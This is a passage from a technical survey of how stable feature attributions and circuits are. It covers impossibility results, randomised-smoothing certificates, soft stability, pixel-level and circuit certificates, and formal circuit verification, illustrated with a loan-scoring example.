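*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a similar result for retraining. It considers three properties of a feature ranking:

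- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features.

The premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a higher attribution and another that does the reverse. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say the first above the second. If the ranking is stable, this order applies to both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must have the opposite order, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

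The two bank models that fitted past records equally well satisfy the premise. One model has derivatives of 2 for income and 1 for balance, and the other has 1 for income and 6 for balance. Either ranking of the two features is wrong for one of the models.

The researchers also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using no assumption beyond this premise. Other results in the paper depend on axioms about how training works, which can be inaccurate. For example, when two features have a correlation of 0.95, the axioms imply that a boosted-tree model uses the favoured feature about 10 times as often as the other. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

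Requiring a feature ranking to agree with most models, rather than all, does not help when two features are interchangeable. If swapping them leaves the data distribution unchanged and training treats them alike, each ranks above the other in half of the models, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them.

Correlated features must also have similar importance for their order to reverse. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Their order never changed, because age contributed about three times as much. Simulations with a correlation of 0.9 also produced no reversals when the two features had true effects of 1.5 and 0.5. The results for closer effects are inconsistent. At a difference of 0.2, reversals occurred in 48% of cases in one experiment and in none in another.

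### The survey of 77 data sets

To measure how common reversals are, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and counted a data set as unstable if at least one pair had the less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable.

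The figure counts a data set as unstable if at least one pair is unstable, so it does not measure the share of rankings that change. In a separate comparison, 1 of 28 pairs was unstable in a California housing data set, and 168 of 435 in a breast cancer data set. In the survey, 35% of data sets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more, which have many more pairs.

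*The Attribution Impossibility* describes 68% as a conservative figure, because a survey of 20 models often misses a pair that reverses only slightly more than 10% of the time. But the survey can also overestimate. A pair that reverses 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold. If a data set had 30 such pairs, all independent, the chance that at least one would cross it would be 90%.

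A simulation of loan refusals used five income features, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging models and reporting ties

The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train M models separately, average their attributions, and report a tie when two features cannot be told apart. The variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/M. The paper compares several approaches on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9:

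| Method | Reversals | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Average of 25 models | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| No ranking when confidence intervals overlap | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

With a finite number of models, two averages are almost never equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper uses a significance test in which two features are tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is Δ and the measured difference has standard deviation σ across models, keeping reversals to 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For tumour perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. A tie between two features may therefore mean only that the analyst trained too few models to separate them.

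Averaging also changes what the explanation describes, from a single model to what the training procedure tends to produce. The average derivatives of the two bank models are 1.5 for income and 3.5 for balance, so balance ranks first. If the first model refused the applicant, this ranking does not explain the refusal, because that model gives more weight to income.

An attribution can be faithful and complete for a past decision by a fixed model. Stability under retraining may not matter in that case, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's next model will rely on the same features.

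The theorem does not cover probabilities, intervals or sets of rankings. An analyst could report that income ranks first in 60% of retrained models, a figure that stabilises as more models are trained. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) also recommends a set of explanations, but for a different reason. Li proves that if a simplified explanation is wrong in some region of the data, a small shift of the data towards that region is enough to expose the error.

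Suppose an explanation of the bank's model subtracts the 6-point penalty from everyone. If 1% of applicants are exempt, the explanation's average error is 0.06 points. If 20% are exempt the next year, the error rises to 1.2 points, although the model has not changed. Li's method combines the set of explanations into one. If the combined explanation is also wrong in some region, the theorem applies to it as well. Showing the explanations separately would at least reveal where they differ.

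### Models whose output jumps

A third conflict arises when the model itself is discontinuous. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* calls an explanation E locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every nearby input x′,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where d is the distance between explanations. If the output jumps by some amount at x, the explanation must jump by at least c times that amount, however close the two inputs are. No locally faithful explanation can therefore be continuous there.

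For applicants with a $4,000 balance, the bank's score jumps by 6 points at an income of $60,000, so a locally faithful explanation must jump by at least 6c. The theorem applies directly to decision trees and other models with thresholds. The scores of an ordinary neural network are continuous, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the inequality still implies that where the score is steep, the explanation must be at least c times as steep.

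Software can meet this definition of faithfulness without showing what income contributes. For example, software that printed the applicant's total score next to "income" and zero next to everything else would be locally faithful with c = 1. Gradient saliency, however, fails the definition at the $60,000 line because the derivatives are the same on both sides.

In the theorem about rankings, "faithful" means agreeing with one model's attributions, which is a different requirement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation's purpose, rather than its form, has to determine what it claims about the model. An impossibility proof for one meaning of faithfulness may not apply to a claim that requires another.

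*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* suggests two remedies, one of which is to smooth the model. For example, the analyst can average the model's score over random errors in income with a standard deviation of $1,000. The jump then becomes a slope of at most 2.4 points per $1,000, on top of the usual 2. But the smoothed model gives an applicant at exactly $60,000 half the penalty, which the bank's model never does.

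The other option is to measure stability only away from the jump. This keeps the original model but provides no guarantee for applicants near the jump, who may have the most reason to ask why they were refused.

### SHAP values can be no more stable than the model

SHAP values add up to the model's score minus a fixed baseline, so their stability limits how much the score can change. Günther and colleagues define SHAP values as locally stable in a region if the SHAP value of each feature j stays within a tolerance εⱼ of its value for the person in question. The score in that region can then differ from the person's score by at most ε₁ + … + ε_d. If it differs by more, at least one SHAP value has exceeded its tolerance.

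With the $70,000 reference applicant, the refused applicant has SHAP values of −43 for income and −13 for balance. For anyone whose income and balance are both within $1,000 of the refused applicant's, the income value stays within 2 points of −43 and the balance value within 1 point of −13. The score therefore stays within 3 points of 98, and it reaches both 95 and 101.

A stable score does not guarantee stable SHAP values, because the effects of changes in different features can cancel in the score. For example, if x always equals y in the data, the model 100x − 100y scores every record 0. With a reference at (0, 0), the SHAP values are 100 and −100 at (1, 1), but 110 and −110 at (1.1, 1.1). They change because SHAP replaces one feature at a time, so it evaluates the model at points where x and y differ and the score is steep.

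Günther and colleagues respond by reporting how stable each explanation is. In one example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age in a model that predicts heart disease. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. A doctor who sees this range knows how far the patient's value applies to similar patients.

They prove that a reader can learn nothing definite about an arbitrarily complex model from SHAP values alone, but that the values become informative when they come with a region and sufficiently small tolerances. Advice on how to get a loan also becomes informative when it comes with a region in which it keeps working. The impossibility theorems do not rule out such statements, because the statements claim stability only where the provider has checked it.

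### Coarser questions

Persistence diagrams avoid all three conflicts, but they record something different, the heights at which regions appear and merge as a threshold falls. For example, consider the set where x² − 1 is at least the threshold, on the interval from −2 to 2. When the threshold is 3, one region appears at each end of the interval, and the two merge when it reaches −1. The diagram therefore contains a point for a second region that lasts from 3 down to −1.

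If the model's output changes by less than 1 everywhere, that region still appears above 2 and merges below 0, so there are still at least two separate ways to qualify at the acceptance threshold of 0. This claim is stable, but it is the same for every user, so users can't use it to decide which way to go.

The diagram of a point cloud does not rank features, so it also cannot reverse the order of two correlated ones. Swapping two columns of a table does not change the straight-line distances between records, so the diagram stays the same. Reporting a tie between interchangeable features also avoids a reversal, because swapping the features leaves the tie unchanged.

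When the output jumps, local faithfulness requires an explanation to change at least in proportion, whereas the stability theorem only limits how much a diagram can change. A diagram can even stay the same when the function changes, as on the earlier three-vertex path, but the location of its features can then jump. Similarly, the subspaces that recur when sparse autoencoders are retrained are more reproducible than individual features but less specific. Some methods for finding circuits also give up detail by abstaining on components they cannot decide on.

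A coarse summary can still be unstable. Feature dimensionality is a single number for how much of a dimension a network devotes to a feature. If Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the measure is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

A feature the network has not learned has a zero vector, and its dimensionality Dᵢ is 0 by convention. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) proves that Dᵢ jumps by exactly 1 at such a feature if some direction is perpendicular to all the other features' vectors. Giving the feature a vector of length 0.001 in that direction barely changes the network but raises Dᵢ from 0 to 1.

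Everywhere else, small changes in the vectors cause proportionally small changes in the measure, but the constant of proportionality grows like 1/‖Wᵢ‖² as the vector shrinks. Halving a vector's length can therefore make its dimensionality four times as sensitive to errors. An analyst could limit the problem by reporting dimensionality only for features whose vectors exceed a minimum length, but this would leave out the weakest features.

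## Certificates for feature attributions

A certificate is a computed proof that one output stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Each new case, such as another applicant or photograph, needs a new computation. Many certificates for attributions rely on smoothing, which replaces an output with the average or majority vote over random perturbations of the input. Averaging over noise also stabilised the locations of topological features.

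Some of the guarantees in this section apply to the model in use, and others apply to a smoothed substitute. They also differ in what they protect, which may be the explanation or only the prediction the model makes when given the highlighted features.

### Randomised smoothing for classifiers

Take any classifier f. Its smoothed version g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on every copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose the leading class wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g returns the same class for every input within a straight-line distance of

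R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With only two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the loan example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $5,000 in both income and balance. The bank's model then refuses about 83% of the noisy copies of the refused applicant. Φ⁻¹ of that share is about 0.96, so the smoothed model refuses everyone within 0.96 × $5,000 = $4,800 of this applicant.

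The vote share gives the fraction of noisy copies that the model approves, but not where they lie. The proof is therefore based on the worst case, in which all the approved copies lie beyond a straight boundary in the direction the applicant moves. For 17% of a bell curve to lie beyond this boundary, the boundary must be 0.96 standard deviations, or $4,800, from the applicant's starting point. Until the applicant crosses it, the model refuses more than half of the copies. The proof holds for any f, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

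In practice, software estimates the vote from a random sample and uses a lower confidence limit for p_A. If the model refused 832 of 1,000 copies, the 99.9% lower limit would be about 79%, and the radius would shrink to about $4,100.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, which can disagree with the bank's model f. An applicant with $50,000 of income and a $10,000 balance has exactly 110 points, so f approves the loan, but g refuses it because only about 41% of the noisy copies qualify.

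Smoothing also costs accuracy. For ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues report the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly, and the share for which it also has a certificate at a given radius:

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

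A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

SmoothGrad averages the explanation by computing the gradient at many noisy copies of the input and reporting the mean. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs on copies of the input with Gaussian noise. It omits LIME's distance weights, penalty and grouping of feature values into bins.

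With unlimited copies, the two methods give the same explanation. For a single feature, the regression slope is the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by σ². Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution, shows that this ratio equals the average derivative.

The lemma applies only to models without jumps. For the bank's model, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as gradient saliency, 2 for income and 1 for balance. C-LIME's scores also reflect the penalty, because some noisy copies don't incur it. With noise of $5,000, its scores for the refused applicant are about 2.06 for income and 1.23 for balance.

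For models whose gradient is never longer than G, the averaged explanation has a Lipschitz bound. Agarwal and colleagues state the constant as G/(2σ), but this is too small. Take f(x) = |x|, whose gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so that G is 1. The averaged gradient rises through zero with a slope of about 0.8/σ, which exceeds 0.5/σ. The proof uses the total variation distance between two bell curves where it needs the whole area between them, which is twice as large. The area calculation that Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner used for unstable locations gives a valid constant:

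2G/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.8 · G/σ.

The corrected bound still does not depend on the number of features, except through G.

At the two nearly identical points in the earlier two-input model, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 gives (1.53, 1.47) and (1.47, 1.53) instead of (2, 1) and (1, 2). As with softplus units, the scores are almost tied.

SmoothGrad leaves the model unchanged, so its output describes how the original model behaves on average around the input. For a continuous model, the output is also the exact gradient of a smoothed model, because averaging the gradients gives the same result as differentiating the average. It does not give the original model's response to a tiny change at the input itself.

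The Lipschitz bound covers the average over infinitely many copies, so a real explanation also has sampling error. To bring SmoothGrad's error below e with probability 1 − δ, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is enough to use

n ≥ C · (G/e)² · ln(d/δ)

copies, where d is the number of features. They do not give a value for C, so an analyst cannot calculate n from the theorem. Their bound for C-LIME has a further factor of d. Real requirements may be modest. In tests on Polish company bankruptcies, online purchases and simulated data, the two methods nearly agreed after 100 copies.

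### Smoother models

An analyst can also leave the explanation method unchanged and rely on the smoothness of the model. Khan and colleagues do this in their SHAP theorem and prove similar bounds for two other types of method.

Methods that remove one feature at a time and record the change in the output have the same constant as SHAP. RISE hides random sets of features and scores each feature by averaging the model's output over the runs in which that feature was visible. Because this score is a single average rather than a difference between two outputs, RISE's constant is half as large. However, the RISE bound requires every nearby pair of inputs to satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

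The theorems can be very conservative. Khan and colleagues compared the share of pairs of nearby inputs that have similar explanations with the share the theorems guarantee. Averaged over a range of constants, the gap was between 0.003 and 0.761, depending on the data, the model and the method. The constants also do not rank the methods correctly. RISE has the smallest constant but gave the least stable explanations of the three methods tested.

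If the model is not smooth enough, its owner can retrain it with a limit on its Lipschitz constant. In an experiment with a four-layer network, this made the explanations for nearby inputs more similar. The guarantee applies to the retrained network, which may make different predictions from the old one.

No amount of smoothness guarantees stable explanations from the common version of LIME that first sorts feature values into bins, because two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin's edge can receive completely different explanations. All these results concern shares of input pairs, so a particular applicant cannot tell from a bound that allows exceptions whether their own explanation is one of them.

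### Adding features to an explanation

Some certificates treat an explanation as a selection of features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP scores. The model makes a prediction from only the selected features, with the rest blanked out. If the selection is enough to explain the prediction, showing a little more of the image should not change it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a model recognised a goldfish from the selected patches but predicted "axolotl" when one more patch was shown.

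An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing any r or fewer unselected features from the whole image leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking every possible addition is infeasible. With 64 patches, 16 of them selected, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to add others, about 280 trillion.

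Multiplicative smoothing makes the check unnecessary. It keeps each visible feature with probability λ, blanks out the others, and averages the model's class probabilities over these random masks. Suppose two selections differ by one feature. The model can react to the difference only when the mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so the average changes by at most λ. Adding r features can therefore lower the leading class by at most rλ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. The prediction is safe up to a radius of

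r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged probabilities. If they are 0.6 and 0.1 and λ is ⅛, the certificate covers any two extra patches.

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius can never exceed 1/(2λ). A smaller λ raises this limit but hides more of the image from the model:

| λ | Largest possible radius | Average number of visible patches, of 16 selected |
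|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 8 |
| ¼ | 2 | 4 |
| ⅛ | 4 | 2 |

The certificate has no sampling error, even though the masks are random. Xue and colleagues give each feature a fixed position on a dial with 64 marks, then turn the whole dial by a random amount. Features that land in the first λ share of the dial stay visible, so each feature still has probability λ of staying visible. Only 64 different masks are possible, so software can run the model on all of them.

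A prediction therefore takes 64 model runs instead of one. The researchers also retrained the models on partly blanked inputs for each value of λ. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50, an image classifier. Missing features affected Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa less.

The certified radii are much smaller than the stability that Xue and colleagues observed. On 250 images, they searched for additions that would change the prediction, and often found none even when they could add up to half of the image. They accept that their analysis is conservative and attribute this to its reliance on a probability gap and a Lipschitz constant. They knew of no other workable approach at the time.

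### The share of additions that matter

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) define the stability rate τ_r as the share of possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged, with each addition equally likely. They call this property soft stability, and use "hard stability" for the earlier requirement that no addition change the prediction.

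An analyst can estimate the rate by drawing N random additions and counting how many preserve the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within e of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

With both e and δ at 0.1, this gives 150 additions.

Suppose an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49 of them. There are about 553 million ways to add at most five of the other 147. The analyst draws 150 of these additions at random, and the prediction stays the same for 138 of them. The estimated rate is 138/150 = 0.92, so with at least 90% confidence the true rate is between 0.82 and 1. Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 would take about 15,000 additions. The required sample size does not depend on the number of patches or the size of the model.

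Jin and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where none of the sampled additions changes the prediction. If the number of samples N is at least ln δ / ln(1 − e), then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share e of all additions would change the prediction. With δ and e both at 0.1, 22 samples are enough. They present the theorem as a way to certify hard stability, but it still permits exceptions. If one particular patch always changed the prediction, about 3.4% of the additions would contain it. A sample of 22 would miss that patch 47% of the time, and a sample of 150 would miss it 0.6% of the time.

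The rate also depends mostly on the largest additions. In the example, 97% of the 553 million possible additions contain exactly five patches, and only 147 contain a single patch. An analyst interested in single patches can set r to 1 and check all of them with 147 model runs.

The method works on the original model, without smoothing, and gives useful estimates at radii far beyond the limit of 1/(2λ), even when additions cover more than half of the patches. On images, selections made with LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those made with two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selections. On short texts, the methods were hard to tell apart.

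Mild smoothing can still help. Jin and colleagues found that keeping at least half of the features generally raised the stability rate and reduced accuracy only slightly. In their theory, smoothing multiplies the gap between a lower bound and 1 by λ, so a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9 when λ is ½. But this calculation assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, and smoothing can reduce that distance too.

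### Certifying a saliency map pixel by pixel

The guarantees about added features do not limit how much an explanation changes when the input changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify the saliency map itself in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They label the top K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant, which turns the map into a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a class. They then apply randomised smoothing to each pixel separately.

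The procedure makes 100 noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each, and takes a vote across the maps at each pixel. If the votes are sufficient to conclude that a pixel's leading class has a probability above τ, the method certifies that class within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ). Otherwise it abstains on that pixel. With the default settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.10 and the confidence is 99.9%.

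Raising τ gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies would not have been enough to certify a pixel, because a class with probability 0.95 wins all 100 votes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the method allows an error of only 0.1%.

The default radius is small. In their fragility experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel value by 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this changes the image by a distance of about 12, roughly 120 times the certified radius.

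Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that the classifiers recognised with high confidence. For maps computed at the input layer, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network according to fixed rules, had the most certified pixels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost none. Certifying RISE takes 600,000 model runs per image, because it uses 6,000 random masks for each of 100 noisy copies.

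RISE was the least stable method in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which mostly used tables of numbers. They compared the scores themselves, whereas the pixel certificates depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. Each RISE score is an average of model outputs, so if the model's confidence drops by 0.1 on every masked copy, all the scores drop by 0.1 and the ranking stays the same.

Maps with no useful content can also have high certification rates. At the final layer, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels on the convolutional networks, because their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. To detect this, Anani and colleagues arranged four images of different classes in a square and checked how many of the certified important pixels lay in the correct quarter. The two methods did no better than chance. At the input layer, when K was 10%, RISE,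 LRP and occlusion placed nearly all of their certified important pixels in the correct quarter.

A third test deleted the certified important pixels and measured the drop in the model's confidence. At the input layer, the drop was steepest for LRP and RISE. At the final layer, deleting the grid patterns also caused steep drops, probably because it damages the whole image. So a large drop does not by itself show that a map found the relevant region.

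### Which model, and which output

The methods answer the two opening questions differently:

| Method | What changes | What the guarantee protects | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME | Input | The averaged explanation | Original, if its gradient is bounded |
| Bounds of Khan and colleagues | Input | Explanations for most nearby pairs | Original, if smooth enough |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Features added to the selection | The prediction | Smoothed |
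| Soft stability | Features added to the selection | The prediction, for a share of additions | Original |
| Pixel certificates | Input | Each certified pixel's class | Original, with a smoothed map |

Jin and colleagues object to multiplicative smoothing because its guarantee covers the smoothed model, which is less accurate than the original. Xue and colleagues had argued that a stability guarantee only makes sense for a model and an explanation method taken together. On this view, people should use the smoothed model. A bank could do so if it accepted the loss of accuracy, but the guarantee would not cover an explanation of why the unsmoothed model had already refused an applicant.

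Soft stability avoids this problem but gives up worst-case protection. The soft stability paper describes its certificates as "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and acknowledges that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. A sampled rate of 0.92 offers little assurance if someone can choose which patches to add.

A guarantee that the prediction is stable also does not guarantee that the explanation is. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and either one is enough for the model to predict "goldfish" whatever else is visible. An explanation that selects only the left fish then has a stability rate of 1, and so does one that selects only the right fish. LIME could select the left fish on one run and the right fish on the next, and both certificates would be valid even though the explanation had changed completely.

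Pixel certificates limit changes in the map, but the model might predict something else when it sees only the pixels marked as important. An analyst who needs both properties could give the original model only those pixels and estimate their stability rate with 150 random additions. The pixels on which the method abstained would be among the possible additions, so the estimate would also reflect how much the prediction depends on them.

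## Certificates for circuits

The circuit an analyst finds depends on the examples used to find it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of certificate for circuits. One bounds how much the circuit can change when the analyst edits the examples, and the other proves that a given circuit stays close to the full model over a continuous region of inputs. Researchers have applied the first kind to GPT-2, but the second has so far worked only on networks with at most 72 components.

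### How circuits depend on the data

To find a circuit, an analyst collects examples of a behaviour, scores each component of the model by its effect on those examples, and keeps the highest-scoring components. A standard test case for language models is indirect object identification. If Jessica and Rachel go to the garden and Rachel gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Jessica". In GPT-2 Small, the components can be the 32,491 connections between the model's parts, which the EAP-IG method scores with integrated gradients.

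In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that common scores for a circuit's faithfulness depend on how the analyst sets up the evaluation. In 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits EAP-IG produced, although the behaviour was the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) cite both findings in *Certified Circuits* and propose a certificate against changes in the data.

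### Voting on components

The method works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example with probability p, runs discovery on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component's vote share is the fraction of runs in which the discovered circuit contains it. For a threshold τ, such as 0.95, the method includes a component if its share is above τ and excludes it if the share is below 1 − τ. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

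This is randomised smoothing with deleted examples in place of Gaussian noise. The certified radius is a number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from comparing two data sets that differ by r edits. With probability at least pʳ, the random deletions remove every example that differs, and discovery then runs on the same data in both cases. The vote share can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a share above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which means that pʳ must be at least 1.5 − τ. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

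For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Then log 0.55 / log 0.6 is 1.17, so the certificate covers one edit. Larger radii require deleting more of the data:

| Deletion probability p | Radius at τ = 0.95 | Examples per run, of 50 | Examples per run, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 7.5 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 | 10 |

With 50 photographs per class, the circuits became much less accurate at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000 per class, certified circuits at radius 59 were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five image data sets.

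The radius reported for the GPT-2 experiments is also 59, but they use only 100 prompts, so its meaning depends on how the software handles empty samples. At p = 0.99, an average run uses one prompt, and about 37% of runs have none. If discovery returned an empty circuit for those runs, no connection could have a vote share above 63%, so none would pass the threshold. If the software instead redrew empty samples, the formula would no longer apply, and the same argument would cover 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

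### What the proof protects

The paper's theorem states that every included component stays included after up to r edits, but its proof establishes the weaker claim that each one keeps a majority of the votes.

A simple counterexample shows that the theorem as stated is false. Suppose discovery includes a certain neuron unless the sample contains one particular mislabelled photograph. If the data set doesn't contain that photograph, the neuron's vote share is 100% and the method includes it. A single edit can add the photograph. With p = 0.6, the deletions remove the photograph in 60% of runs, so the neuron's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the method abstains and the neuron drops out of the circuit.

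The proof shows that no component can switch from included to excluded within r edits, and that every included component would belong to the majority-vote circuit of any data set within the radius. But the certified circuit can still change, and in the paper's own comparison, certified circuits were clearly more accurate than majority-vote circuits on all five image data sets.

Protecting the threshold itself is much harder. Even a unanimous vote can fall to pʳ, so pʳ must stay above τ. With τ = 0.95, a single edit requires p above 0.95, and p = 0.99 allows at most five edits instead of 59.

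Neither version covers the paraphrasing experiment that motivated the work. Paraphrasing all 100 prompts counts as 100 edits, even if every prompt keeps its meaning.

### Accuracy, size and overlap

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set every other component to zero and measured how often the remaining network gave the right answer. They found the circuits for an image classifier, ResNet-101, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested them on other collections as well. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, with the share of components kept in brackets:

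| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the known classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

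The researchers tested each circuit only on images assigned to its own class, so these accuracies don't show whether a circuit can distinguish that class from others. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% as a crocodile circuit. Such a bias could explain part of the gain over the full model. The 98% on ImageNet-O also suggests this bias, because those images show objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and the circuits still output the assigned class. The researchers also ran the ImageNet test on the same photographs they had used to find the circuits.

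The improvement over ordinary circuits depends on the scoring method and the network. When the researchers scored components by average activation, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. On a Vision Transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

On GPT-2, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the original type, but the certified ones were smaller. They kept 13% of the connections instead of 30% for indirect object identification, and 1% instead of 4% for a task about predicting years. On a version of the first task with added distractions, the certified circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%. The certified circuits had two extra settings to tune, the threshold and the deletion probability, and these results use the best values for each task.

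Anani and colleagues also reran circuit discovery on each shifted collection and compared the new circuit with the original. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, though results for both kinds varied widely on ImageNet-O. The comparison used the circuit size at which certification had its largest advantage in accuracy, so the result may not hold at other sizes.

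Repeating the whole procedure with 40 random seeds gave an average overlap of 0.973, which shows that 1,000 votes are enough to make the result repeatable on the same photographs. Certifying a circuit took only 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit, because the software can store and reuse each image's scores.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A circuit can agree with the model on every example tested and still disagree on nearby inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) rules this out with network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region.

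They call a circuit C input-robust over a region Z if

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f is the full model and f_C is the model with every component outside the circuit fixed at a chosen value. Suppose the bank's model has one component each for income, balance and the penalty, and the proposed circuit leaves out the balance component, fixing it at 4 points. For the refused applicant, who has a $4,000 balance, the circuit and the model both give 98. For someone with the same income and a $5,000 balance, the model gives 99 and the circuit still gives 98. If the region allows the balance to vary by $1,000 either way, the circuit is input-robust with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 0.5, although it is exact for the original applicant.

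A second property, patching robustness, concerns the fixed values. The circuit runs on the original input while the components outside it take any values they would have for some input in the region. Here the balance component could contribute 3 to 5 points, so the output again moves by at most 1.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. Discovery starts from the full model and goes through the components one at a time, removing each only if the proof still succeeds without it.

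They compared this with the same procedure using only sampled inputs. Each circuit had to explain three images of one class, and the region contained every image whose pixels differed only slightly from one of the three.

| Data | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuit | Size of verified circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
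| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

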